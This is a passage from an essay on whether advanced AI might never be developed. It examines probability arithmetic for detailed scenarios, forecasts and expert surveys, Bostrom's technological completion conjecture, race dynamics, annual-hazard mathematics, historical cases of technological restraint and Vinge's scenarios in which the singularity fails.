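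If this is right, the same account of a lasting AI treaty would seem more plausible in a defense ministry's report than in a campaign leaflet, even though the treaty's prospects would be the same. Political habit can also affect how plausible a scenario seems. Nikolova and Todorova, of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, argue that futures politicians dismiss as remote can still be reasonable and coherent.

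### Why detail lowers probability

Adding a detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable, because every world that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. The probability that events A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, and the second factor is at most 1.

Consider the earlier story in which a lull in AI research leads to a ban. The following numbers are invented.

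| Scenario | Chance of the new detail, given the rest | Chance of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Governments impose an effective worldwide ban on AI that does its own research | | 10% |
| They do so during a technical lull | 40% | 4% |
| They enforce it with inspectors in chip factories | 50% | 2% |
| Chipmakers stop adding capacity | 30% | 0.6% |

The finished story is about 17 times less likely than the bare claim at the top, although it may well seem more convincing. A critic who proves that chipmakers would never stop expanding therefore removes only 0.6 of the original 10 percentage points. The other 9.4 come from bans that arise in other ways.

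Detail is still useful because it makes a claim possible to check. "Governments ban it" is too vague to examine, but an author who tries to write out the steps may find that no version works, which would mean the 10% estimate was too high from the start. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) warns against putting numbers on uncertainties without good grounds, and equally against overlooking possibilities that matter. Dismissing non-development after refuting one detailed story is an example of the second mistake.

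### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of steps in this way to argue that AI would take longer than most experts thought. Their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, put the chance of transformative AGI by that year at 0.4%. They wrote it for an essay contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave AGI by 2043 chances of about 10% to 45%.

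In keeping with the contest's high standard, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took "transformative AGI" to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than it costs to pay a human, and that companies have already deployed at scale. They divided the path to it into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Estimate | Main reason for doubt |
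|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Nobody knew how, though progress was promising |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% | Many skills take people years of trial and feedback |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | Basic tasks were unsolved after decades |
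| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% | AGI might need a billion silicon wafers |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Fears about jobs and security would push governments to act |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | An early AGI might advise slowing down |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan could halt most AI chip production |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Engineered pandemics would become easier |
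| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | A severe one might cut off investment |

The obvious objection is that the product of ten numbers below 1 is nearly always small. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that such a framework is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say the result would be too low if the estimator missed alternative paths to the goal or estimated each step without fully taking the earlier successes into account.

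A made-up example shows how large the second error can be. Suppose that half of all possible futures are favorable to AI, and in those each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time. In the other half, each step succeeds only 50% of the time. A forecaster who considers each step in isolation will correctly give it a 74.5% chance of success, and multiplying the ten chances together gives about 5%. The true chance that all ten succeed is about 45%, because early successes are strong evidence that the future is a favorable one, which makes the later steps much more likely to succeed.

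Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe they avoided both errors. They chose broad steps that do not depend on one particular technical approach. They also assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than the world of 2023, and would face greater risks of war and regulation. This defense of the method is reasonable, but several of the estimates look much less plausible now.

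As of December 2026, the estimates of 60% for the algorithms and 40% for fast learning look too low. Developers now have methods that keep producing better systems, although today's leading models are not transformative AGI and have the weaknesses in judgment that METR found. The probability for cost also looks too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the brain as a guide to how much computing AGI would need, and they put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. At that rate, each human equivalent would need at least 100,000 of the leading AI chips of 2023. Current models do expert work in mathematics and programming with far less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for AGI needing thousands of times less computing than the brain, but they gave that possibility too little weight.

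If the first three steps are certain and the other estimates stay the same, the product rises from 0.4% to about 10%. Much of the remaining doubt comes from the last five steps, which mostly concern delay and together have a 38% chance of going well. A depression that delays AGI until 2045 would make a forecast for 2043 wrong, but it would not prevent AGI permanently. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that AGI is likely, and they give transformative AGI much better odds after 2043.

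The high bar also lowered the result. Advanced AI only has to match people at intellectual work, so it does not need robots, low running costs or a huge expansion in chip production. Removing those three steps and keeping the original numbers for the rest gives about 9%, more than twenty times the published figure.

People who think advanced AI is inevitable can make the same mistake by listing ten things that a permanent ban requires and multiplying separate estimates of each. The result can be far too low, because meeting some requirements can make the others easier to meet. A world that has kept a treaty for fifty years has working inspectors and governments that are used to complying, so the treaty is probably safer in its fifty-first year than in its first. The chances of a ban, a collapse and a technical failure also have to be added together, since any one of them would be enough to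 prevent advanced AI.

### What experts have said about "never"

Expert surveys help little with that total. The most direct evidence is an old survey from 2012 and 2013, in which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers and theorists when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Each of the 170 respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this, or ticked a box marked "never".

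Only two people (1.2%) ticked "never" when asked when the chance of such machines existing would reach 10%. Seven (4.1%) did so for a 50% chance and 28 (16.5%) for a 90% chance. The 28, about one expert in six, therefore saw a serious possibility, of at least 10%, that such machines would never exist, though some of them may still have thought the machines very likely. The seven thought "never" at least as likely as not.

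Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the answers are mainly about whether the technology is possible and within human ability. The answers also predate modern language models, and the same people might answer very differently today. The far larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues can't provide an updated figure, because its analysis didn't allow for the possibility of "never".

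More recent forecasts focus on dates. The judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at 10% to 45%. That left at least 55% for "later or never", and they did not indicate how to divide it between the two. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 leaves out a deliberate slowdown, which is one of the main ways advanced AI might never arrive.

Someone can be confident that advanced AI will eventually arrive if nothing stops it and still see a fairly high chance that it will never be developed. Suppose they are 95% sure of that forecast but see a 10% chance that a ban or a collapse will stop development permanently. Their total probability of "never" is 10% plus 5% of the remaining 90%, or 14.5%. More than two-thirds of that total comes from the chance of a ban or collapse, which the 95% forecast excludes.

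None of these numbers deserves much trust, because no one has a track record on questions like this. Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, and a forecast that advanced AI will never be developed can be proven wrong, but there is no date on which it could be confirmed.

### Four tests for the scenarios that follow

Without reliable probabilities, a reader can still ask four things of any non-development scenario.

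- Mechanism: what stops advanced AI, and why do the people involved act as the story requires? *Polyscene* (2026), which sets out a formal method for generating scenarios, requires every action to serve one of the actor's goals and every event to have a causal connection to the rest. Its example is a cartel that is able to impose an embargo but has no stated reason to do so. Similarly, a government's power to close its AI laboratories does not explain why it would use that power.
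- Fit with present facts: does the story start from December 2026, with very capable models already in use, large companies racing to improve them and rivals trying to catch up? A scenario that needs AI to have stalled last year has already failed.
- Consistency: can all the parts hold at the same time, and do they support one another? An author should check groups of three or more conditions as well as pairs.
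- Durability: what keeps the obstacle in place after a scientific breakthrough, a change of government or a large fall in the price of computing? For "never", the yearly chance of someone building advanced AI also has to keep shrinking.

A scenario that passes the first three tests but fails on durability is a credible account of a delay, which could still last for centuries.

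## The argument that advanced AI is inevitable

Many people doubt that any non-development scenario could pass the durability test, because they think people eventually build whatever is possible and useful. The best-known form of this belief is the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009) proposed in *The Future of Humanity*. It states that unless research and development effectively cease, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

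Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. The space in the box represents every basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The way someone pours the sand determines where it piles up first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. Funding decisions can likewise change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones people eventually get. Scientists may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

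Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to reach, however long they tried. People might also be able to develop a capability but never do so, even while other research continued. A permanent ban on advanced AI in a world with thriving science would probably be such a case, so anyone who thinks the ban could last forever has to doubt the conjecture. Bostrom offers no proof of the conjecture, and presents it as a bolder version of the claim that people will eventually obtain *most* such capabilities. Under that weaker claim, advanced AI could be an exception.

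Bostrom proposed the conjecture again in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*. The forum's summary omits the words "important" and "basic" and covers all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. This makes the conjecture much easier to refute, since nobody expects people to build every possible useless machine. The main argument of *Superintelligence* doesn't depend on inevitability. In *The Central Argument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning, the premise is only that superintelligence this century is "a serious possibility", and one recommendation is to develop it more slowly.

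### From the conjecture to advanced AI

Applied to advanced AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI is possible.
2. It would provide an important basic capability.
3. Research and development will not effectively cease.
4. If they don't cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.
5. Therefore, somebody will eventually build advanced AI.

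The human brain is the usual evidence that advanced AI is possible. Fernando Borretti, whose decision tree of AI futures appeared earlier, accepts this premise but rejects the conclusion that advanced AI is inevitable. In *On Inevitability* (2026), Borretti reasons that evolution produced nervous systems without being able to plan or easily backtrack, so engineers can probably do better. Bostrom adds that engineers could scan a brain in great detail and simulate it on a computer, which would require little understanding of intelligence.

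The computer scientist Erik Larson disagrees. Taipei Times (2024) summarizes his view that human intelligence is more than calculation and problem solving, and that AI systems will therefore never have true intelligence. Larson may be right about minds, but a system that took over scientific research would meet the definition of advanced AI whether or not it truly understood anything.

Advanced AI could still be possible but too hard to build. Bostrom argues that difficulty alone would only delay a technology, as long as people can divide the task into feasible steps. Difficulty could block a technology permanently if, for example, it required a complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or from separately tested parts. AI doesn't look like this so far, since developers improve their models by trial and error.

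The premise about capability is open to doubt because the conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines. If the important capability is curing most diseases or proving hard theorems, people might obtain it with tool AI and never build anything more general. The argument works only if "machines doing virtually all intellectual work without people" is itself a basic capability, rather than one way of obtaining others.

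Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers discussed earlier, questions whether the capability would be worth having. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) compares AI that would probably destroy its makers to a machine that spreads caviar on roads. She argues that people could build either but have no economic incentive to. This objection depends on the builders recognizing the danger, and Grace allows that they may not, or that they may care more about scientific success than about later harm.

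The premise that research continues is fairly strong. A global collapse might interrupt research, but Bostrom finds it hard to think of one that people survive but can never rebuild from. Banning AI research alone would not make the premise false, because the rest of science would go on. Chips would get faster and neuroscientists would learn more about the brain, so a forbidden project would become easier each decade. Anyone constructing a scenario in which advanced AI is never developed therefore has to either assume a very broad halt to research or explain why AI is an exception to the conjecture.

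The conjecture also does not establish that advanced AI is inevitable because, as Bostrom points out, obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. Suppose that every major government knows how to build advanced AI but no one builds it. People have arguably obtained the capability, so the conjecture could be true even though advanced AI has not been developed. Human cloning may already be a capability that people have obtained but not used.

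The evidence for the conjecture itself is mostly historical. The most extreme version of the argument is in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay by Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate work. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley and argues that people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever they choose now, and that bans can only delay this. Its evidence includes inventions that two people made independently at almost the same time, such as the telephone and the modern method of smelting aluminum. It also cites the similar institutions that the Aztecs and the Spanish developed in isolation from each other.

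These examples suggest that invention comes quickly once the necessary parts exist and people want the result. But people wanted all of these inventions, so they are poor evidence about a technology that many people want to prevent. Even inventions that people want can arrive late. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming saw mold kill bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. In a rebuttal of the essay, the Cosmos Institute accepts that technological forces are powerful but argues that people have steered technology before and may be able to again.

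### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Bostrom's argument concerns the very long run. Inside AI companies, a more common argument is about competition: advanced AI would be so useful that if one company or country held back, another would build it, probably less responsibly. The journalist Garrison Lovely describes this reasoning in a Guardian article, *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). Lovely quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible".

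The competitive argument is stronger the more potential builders there are, since only one of them has to develop advanced AI. Suppose each has a 90% chance of holding back for the next decade and decides independently. If there are 50, the chance that all hold back is about 0.5%. With ten it is about 35%, and with two it is 81%.

Borretti argues that very few companies and countries are competing to build advanced AI. By Borretti's count, there are in effect two frontier companies, both in the same city, and only two countries in the race, the United States and China. The companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars to improve their models slightly, use much the same methods and hire from the same small group of researchers. Google also builds leading models, so two companies is probably too low a count, but three or four would hardly weaken the argument. Borretti adds that nuclear proliferation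 once looked far more inevitable than advanced AI does now, when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted nuclear weapons.

The hardware is concentrated too. Training a leading model takes huge arrays of chips from an industry that Lovely calls "absurdly monopolistic". Governments could therefore write rules that affect only developers who can spend more than $100 million on a single training run, without monitoring everyone who owns a computer. That advantage may not last. If the cost of building advanced AI falls to a million dollars, there will be thousands of potential builders, and by the arithmetic above, preventing its development will be hopeless without some form of enforcement.

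The builders' decisions also aren't independent. Each company has more reason to race if it sees its rivals racing, and less if it sees them stop. Borretti thinks this could favor restraint, because if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and neither side wants to destroy itself.

The incentive to race depends on what each government believes. If both think the winner will dominate the loser, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each expects to do better by building advanced AI regardless of what the other does. If both think the winner would lose control of its own system, building it looks like a mistake even without a rival, and the dilemma disappears. Grace gives the example of eating sand, which people avoid without a treaty because hardly anyone has a reason to do it.

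Lovely reports that Altman and the heads of the other top AI companies consider extinction from AI a real possibility, but so far they have kept building it. They may think that the risk is small, that they can manage it better than their competitors, or that the benefits justify it. Borretti's argument depends on them or their governments believing that the danger is both large and hard to avoid.

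The same disagreement affects the economic part of the argument. Borretti answers the objection that nobody would pass up a trillion dollars by saying that humans wouldn't receive the money for long, since they would lose control of an economy run by superintelligent machines. This will convince only readers who already expect that outcome. Borretti also replies that rich societies already give up valuable technologies, such as nuclear power, out of caution. This claim is easier to test. Lovely similarly notes that governments have reasons to restrain companies because they care about employment and social stability as well as growth.

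Neither Borretti nor Lovely argues that advanced AI will never be developed. Borretti objects that "inevitable" covers the whole future, in which almost anything will happen, and suggests replacing it with "*n*-inevitable", meaning inevitable within *n* years. Borretti then denies that AGI is 5-inevitable or that superintelligence is 10-inevitable. Lovely concedes that if humans last for many millennia, we can't know that they won't eventually build AGI, but insists that it matters whether they do so in five years or a hundred. Lovely later developed the case against the AI race in a book, *Obsolete*, reviewed in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026).

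This is a good reply to people who say that resistance is pointless. Grace suspects that they treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all, which is a mistake. But the reply doesn't refute Bostrom's long-run argument.

### What "never" requires

The long-run argument is easiest to assess using the annual hazard. If the hazards in successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of still having no advanced AI after T years is

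(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T).

When h is small, 1 − h is very close to e^(−h), so the product is roughly e raised to minus the sum of all the hazards. The chance that advanced AI is never developed is therefore above zero only if the hazards have a finite sum. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to argue that if civilizations repeatedly collapse and recover, somebody eventually breaks out of the cycle unless the chance of doing so shrinks fast enough.

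The table shows how much the pattern matters.

| Hazard in the first year | Later hazard | No advanced AI after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Stays the same | 37% | 0.004% (about 1 in 23,000) | 0% |
| 1% | Halves every 50 years | 58% | 48% | 48% |
| 10% | Halves every 50 years | 0.4% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 10% | Halves every 5 years | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% divided by the number of the year (10%, 5%, 3.3%…) | 59% | 47% | 0% |

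If the annual hazard of advanced AI being developed starts at 1% and declines smoothly, halving every 50 years, the hazards add up to about 0.73. The probability that it is never developed is then e^(−0.73), or about 48%, even though no obstacle ever reduces the hazard to zero.

The starting hazard is a bigger problem. Several current forecasts put advanced AI, or something close to it, within a few years if nobody deliberately slows its development, which implies a hazard today far above 1%. If the hazard starts at 10% and halves every 50 years, there is almost no chance that advanced AI is never developed. It has to halve about every five years to give roughly even odds. A scenario that begins in December 2026 therefore needs an obstacle that appears soon and strengthens quickly, and a cultural change over several generations would come too late.

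In the bottom row, the hazard keeps falling, but too slowly for its sum over time to be finite, so the chance of "never" is zero. There would still be a 24% chance of having no advanced AI after a million years, so the mathematical condition for "never" is stricter than any that matters for policy.

A forecaster's hazard can also fall because time passes without advanced AI. Suppose the forecaster gives equal odds to a world where advanced AI is fairly easy, with a hazard of 5% a year, and one where it is very hard, with a hazard of 0.1%. Their combined hazard starts at about 2.6%. After a century without advanced AI, they will be almost certain they are in the hard world, and their estimate will have dropped to about 0.13%. But it will never fall below 0.1%, so the chance of "never" is still zero. For "never" to have a nonzero probability, at least one of the worlds they consider possible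 has to contain an obstacle that is permanent or keeps getting stronger.

### What could make the hazard fall

Cheaper computing, the spread of methods, and useful discoveries in other sciences all push the hazard up. For it to fall quickly, something has to outweigh all of these.

Restrictions sometimes make a technology harder to develop over time. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes how nuclear power at first became cheaper with every doubling of capacity, as new technologies usually do. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led American companies to build fewer plants and run fewer small experiments with new designs. The companies learned less about building cheaply, so costs rose, which discouraged further construction. If governments stopped companies from selling more capable AI, the companies might also have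 less money and skill to develop it. Korzekwa is very unsure about this, because developers may be able to make dangerous progress with little deployment.

People might also get better at coordinating. The AI researcher Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that Mechanize treats humanity's poor coordination as fixed. He argues that humanity is "not currently a very coordinated agent" but could become one, and that a civilization that acted intentionally could choose its technologies. If coordination improved gradually, the hazard would gradually fall. It is hard to say how likely this is, or whether it could happen soon enough to matter.

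Bostrom sets out four difficulties for any story in which humanity permanently gives up technological development beyond some level:

- Enough people have to become unwilling to continue.
- The decision has to apply everywhere, with no country or underground movement carrying on the research.
- It has to last for tens of thousands of years or more.
- Whatever makes all this possible must not itself transform the human condition, as mind control or total surveillance might.

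Bostrom discusses all the technologies that could bring about a radically different, "posthuman" condition, including biotechnology and nanotechnology. Giving up only advanced AI is a smaller sacrifice and would probably meet less resistance, but progress in other fields would keep making AI easier to build. The last difficulty has a close parallel for AI, because if enforcing a ban requires AI monitors that can outthink any human researcher, the enforcers will have built what they wanted to prevent.

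Bostrom thinks a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapse and recovery, because a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers might deliberately keep things as they are. This is perhaps the clearest way for the chance of developing advanced AI in any given year to fall toward zero, though it is an unattractive one.

### What history suggests

If people nearly always build valuable technologies when they can, cases where they hold back should be rare. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, looked for such cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog. In a later comment, Maas said the list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis.

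Some of them are long delays, which Maas groups by apparent cause.

| Cause of delay | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an easy improvement | Weavers got the flying shuttle in 1733, after about 5,000 years of weaving |
| Uncertainty about the law | England had no mechanized sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them |
| Local culture | American drivers turned away from electric cars, partly because gasoline cars seemed more masculine |
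| Government policy | Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years |
| Political infighting | Rivalries slowed India's nuclear weapons program and the Soviet Union's early long-range missiles |
| Earlier technical choices | Computer hardware suited other kinds of AI, which may have held back neural networks for decades |

Some of these explanations are doubtful. The limits of early batteries probably explain the decline of electric cars at least as well as masculinity does. More importantly, every delay in the table has ended. Japan has firearms, India has nuclear weapons, and neural networks are the basis of today's AI. These cases are good evidence that people can delay a useful technology for a long time, but they are also consistent with the completion conjecture.

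The more relevant cases are technologies that people deliberately abandoned, or planned but never pursued. Maas reports that states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Lovely writes that many analysts in the 1960s and 1970s feared that every country able to build the bomb would do so, and credits deliberate diplomacy, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, with preventing this.

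This counts strongly against the idea that states always take a military advantage when they can. But nine states have nuclear weapons today, so governments have only limited the bomb's spread, whereas non-development would require that nobody ever built one. The bomb's origin provides a better argument. Lovely quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks that if the United States had not built an atomic bomb during the Second World War, it is unclear when or even whether anyone would have. This is an expert's judgment about a history that didn't happen, so it is weak evidence, but it casts doubt on the claim that the bomb was bound to arrive around 1945.

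Radiological weapons come closer to non-development. These weapons would have spread radioactive "death dust" to poison people or land without a nuclear explosion. Maas reports that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave them up, even though attempts to agree on a treaty failed. But a state that already has nuclear bombs gains little from radioactive dust, so these countries may have given the weapons up because they were redundant rather than out of self-control. Advanced AI has no obvious substitute that would make it redundant in the same way.

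Nuclear-powered aircraft could have flown for very long periods without refueling. Maas attributes their abandonment to cost and concern about risk. The United States canceled its program in 1961, after about 15 years of work. A reactor needs heavy shielding to protect the crew, and a crash could spread radioactive material. Long-range missiles were also taking over much of the bomber's job, so here too people gave up something that had become less useful.

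These examples support the main objection to the survey, that many technologies went unbuilt because they were too expensive or didn't work well. Maas accepts this for some cases but thinks historians can also make the opposite mistake. When a state turns down a technology because of risk or moral concern, later observers may assume that it was never viable and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been. In some cases, states appear to have held back because of public pressure, concern for their international standing or treaty commitments.

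Maas also argues that the list is probably too short. New weapons and failed arms treaties are memorable, while technologies that nobody built "are more likely to end up as obscure footnotes". Others left no public record, or look so strange now that nobody realizes they were once serious options. This bias is real, but the list is also biased in the other direction, because people later return to some abandoned technologies. Maas lists cruise missiles powered by nuclear ramjets, which the United States declined to pursue, but Russia has since developed and tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The list also includes an American military program to develop "machines that think", which ended in the early 1990s, although others are still pursuing that goal.

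### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried to separate restraint from ordinary lack of interest. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. The nuclear aircraft doesn't qualify, to the extent that it was abandoned because of its own costs.

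The group has investigated three cases in detail. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up in each:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power could have brought some countries that restricted it $1 billion to $10 billion a year and saved 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
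- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion during the covid pandemic and saved 100,000 to a million lives.

In all three, Korzekwa finds that social norms did much to hold the technology back, especially where regulators could enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics might have lost its reputation and perhaps its business. Regulators also had more reason to block than to approve, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Norms against a technology can therefore survive even when society loses a great deal because of them.

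Korzekwa mainly questions who would have received the benefits. Faster vaccines would have helped everyone, but it's unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling them two months earlier. The incentive for any one company or government may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies, by contrast, expect to charge for what they build.

The three cases are also weak evidence that a technology can be stopped permanently. France built many nuclear plants while Italy banned them, and researchers did eventually run a covid challenge trial. Geoengineering is the most worrying precedent for the hope that a taboo could stop AI research. Climate scientists avoided the subject for years, until a prominent scientist broke the taboo in 2006. Korzekwa reports that the number of papers on it then increased more than twentyfold in two years. The norm against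 studying geoengineering depended on a small community and failed quickly, although nobody has deployed the technology on a large scale.

Human cloning and genetic modification are probably better precedents. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of people, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. A scientist in China did edit the genes of babies, and went to prison for it. Others did not follow, so for most purposes the norm held. But a single violation is enough to make a claim of "never" false, even if the person responsible is punished. The consequences of breaking a ban on advanced AI once might also be much harder to contain.

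Mirror life is a newer case. It would consist of organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life, and immune systems might fail to recognize them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working toward such organisms, warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. They did so before anyone could build one and before any industry depended on the technology. This is how restraint ought to work, but it has not yet been tested by mirror organisms that are cheap and easy to make.

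### How far the precedents apply to AI

Maas does not think restraint would be easy for AI. Past technologies were easier to give up when they required long, uncertain development with no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public strongly disliked them. In 2022, Maas judged that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. The first condition looks even weaker now, since companies earn large sums from every new generation of models. Public dislike, however, may be getting stronger. Lovely reports that large majorities of Americans have opposed superhuman AI on the few occasions when pollsters asked, and that opposition has grown as AI has spread.

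Korzekwa adds that the taboo on geoengineering took hold in a young field, whereas many people have already built careers in AI. Inspectors can recognize a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a data center that is training a new model may look much like one that is updating a search engine. If a country builds two nuclear plants instead of one, the risk roughly doubles, but a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world. AI rules that worked only as well as those for nuclear power might therefore not be enough.

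Even the best precedents are too short to support "never". No one is known to have cloned a human being in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep was born. If the chance of this happening had been 0.1% a year, there would have been a 97% chance of seeing no human clones in that time. At 1% a year the chance would have been 74%, and even at 9.5% it would have been 5%. Thirty years of restraint is therefore too short to show whether a norm would probably last for centuries or probably fail within a lifetime. More cases help only if they resemble each other, and nuclear aircraft, vaccine trials and cloned humans have little in common. History gives good reason to think that people could hold back advanced AI for decades, but anyone who predicts that they will do so forever needs a separate reason to expect the annual chance of its development to keep falling.

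## Scenarios in which the technology fails or civilisation collapses

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the best-known description of a future in which engineers never manage to build advanced AI, though he didn't expect that future. He had popularized the "technological singularity", the idea that people will soon create, or become, beings that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative way. AI could be advanced without being that capable. Vinge thought events after the singularity were as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

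In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation's seminars on long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) looked for futures without a singularity that people might survive. Planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal in such futures, whereas his own theory implied that nobody could plan for the unimaginable future after a singularity. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he also found many catastrophes plausible.

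### The Age of Failed Dreams

In Vinge's account, the singularity never comes because people never learn to write the software. Programmers attempt larger and larger projects to exploit faster computers, and the projects fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Vinge cited expensive failures that had already happened at the FBI and the American tax agency. Attempts at total automation go worst, because a bug in a fully automatic flight control system could send a dozen aircraft to the same point, whereas human controllers occasionally steer two into each other.

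The trouble then spreads to hardware. Customers stop paying for faster chips that no software can use, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, fails even though physics would have allowed it to continue. Materials research also stagnates, partly because it depends on new generations of computers. Data storage keeps improving longest, so the world has excellent entertainment and enormous databases that nobody can use properly. By 2040, the singularity has still not happened, and the enthusiasts who expected it are living in old people's homes.

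This is a good mechanism because each failure gives somebody a reason to invest less, and nobody has to decide against AI. But it matches present conditions poorly.

| Vinge's symptom | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software remains the work of human engineers | AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and people direct and review it |
| The largest software projects fail beyond disguise | The largest AI models have kept improving |
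| Total automation fails spectacularly | Some serious outages, but no general retreat from automation |
| Demand for advanced hardware falls | AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it on computing |
| Nobody can exploit the huge databases | Language models learn from much of the public internet |
| Strong AI and molecular manufacturing never arrive | Neither has clearly arrived |

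The first symptom matters most because the others follow from it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) think AGI is mathematically impossible, but even they call language models "very effective and efficient" in software engineering if people review the output carefully. In the same work, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they also complain of high error rates and maintenance costs, and cite Amazon's outages of March 2026. Human engineers clearly still have work to do, but language models now do some of the work of producing software.

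In an earlier talk to programmers, Vinge (2005) listed "the end of software engineering" among the signs that a singularity was near. He said programming would come to resemble training, teaching or evolution, and the software would waste computing power in ways that were hard to trace. This fairly describes how developers now make neural networks. By Vinge's signs, the world has moved toward the singularity since 2007.

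The forecast of failure once seemed much more plausible. An older essay on the website Edge said that none of the symptoms of a singularity had appeared and argued that a singularity "has no business model". AI companies now have a business model, but the later steps in the sequence Vinge described could still happen. If AI stopped earning enough to pay for the next generation of chips, manufacturers might cut back, and research that depends on those chips would slow.

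### Three paths after the failure

Vinge then followed the world without a singularity for about 50,000 years, along three paths.

In Vinge's scenario "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation under mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring an attack by threatening to annihilate the attacker. They go to war one "bad afternoon", and the survivors return to Stone Age conditions and gradually die out. Vinge thought people had forgotten how narrowly the world escaped such a war between 1970 and 1990, when countries could have fired tens of thousands of warheads within days.

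"The Golden Age" is the optimistic scenario. The population settles peacefully at around three billion, and education, hope and good communication make ordinary people wiser than their elites. Medicine lets people stay young for centuries, so they have a personal stake in the distant future. They can also slowly and safely test different ways of living.

In "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries of various sizes follow one another. The heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools. Vinge feared that this scenario was much more plausible than "The Golden Age" and thought it the most probable of the three.

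In A Return to MADness, advanced AI is never developed, but only because humanity goes extinct. In The Golden Age, humanity survives and has peace, education and tens of thousands of years to solve the software problem that people failed to solve in the twenty-first century. Vinge gives no reason why they would keep failing. He expected that the species would at some point "become something greater" even without a singularity.

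Vinge's main safety proposal makes it even harder to construct a scenario in which advanced AI is never developed. He wanted self-sufficient settlements in space, eventually perhaps thousands of separate civilizations, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. But each settlement is another place where someone might build advanced AI.

### The claim that no machine could do it

Vinge thought the software might be too hard for people to write. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could ever write it. A computer runs algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model. They say that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially. Faster computers wouldn't help, because there would still be no adequate model for them to run.

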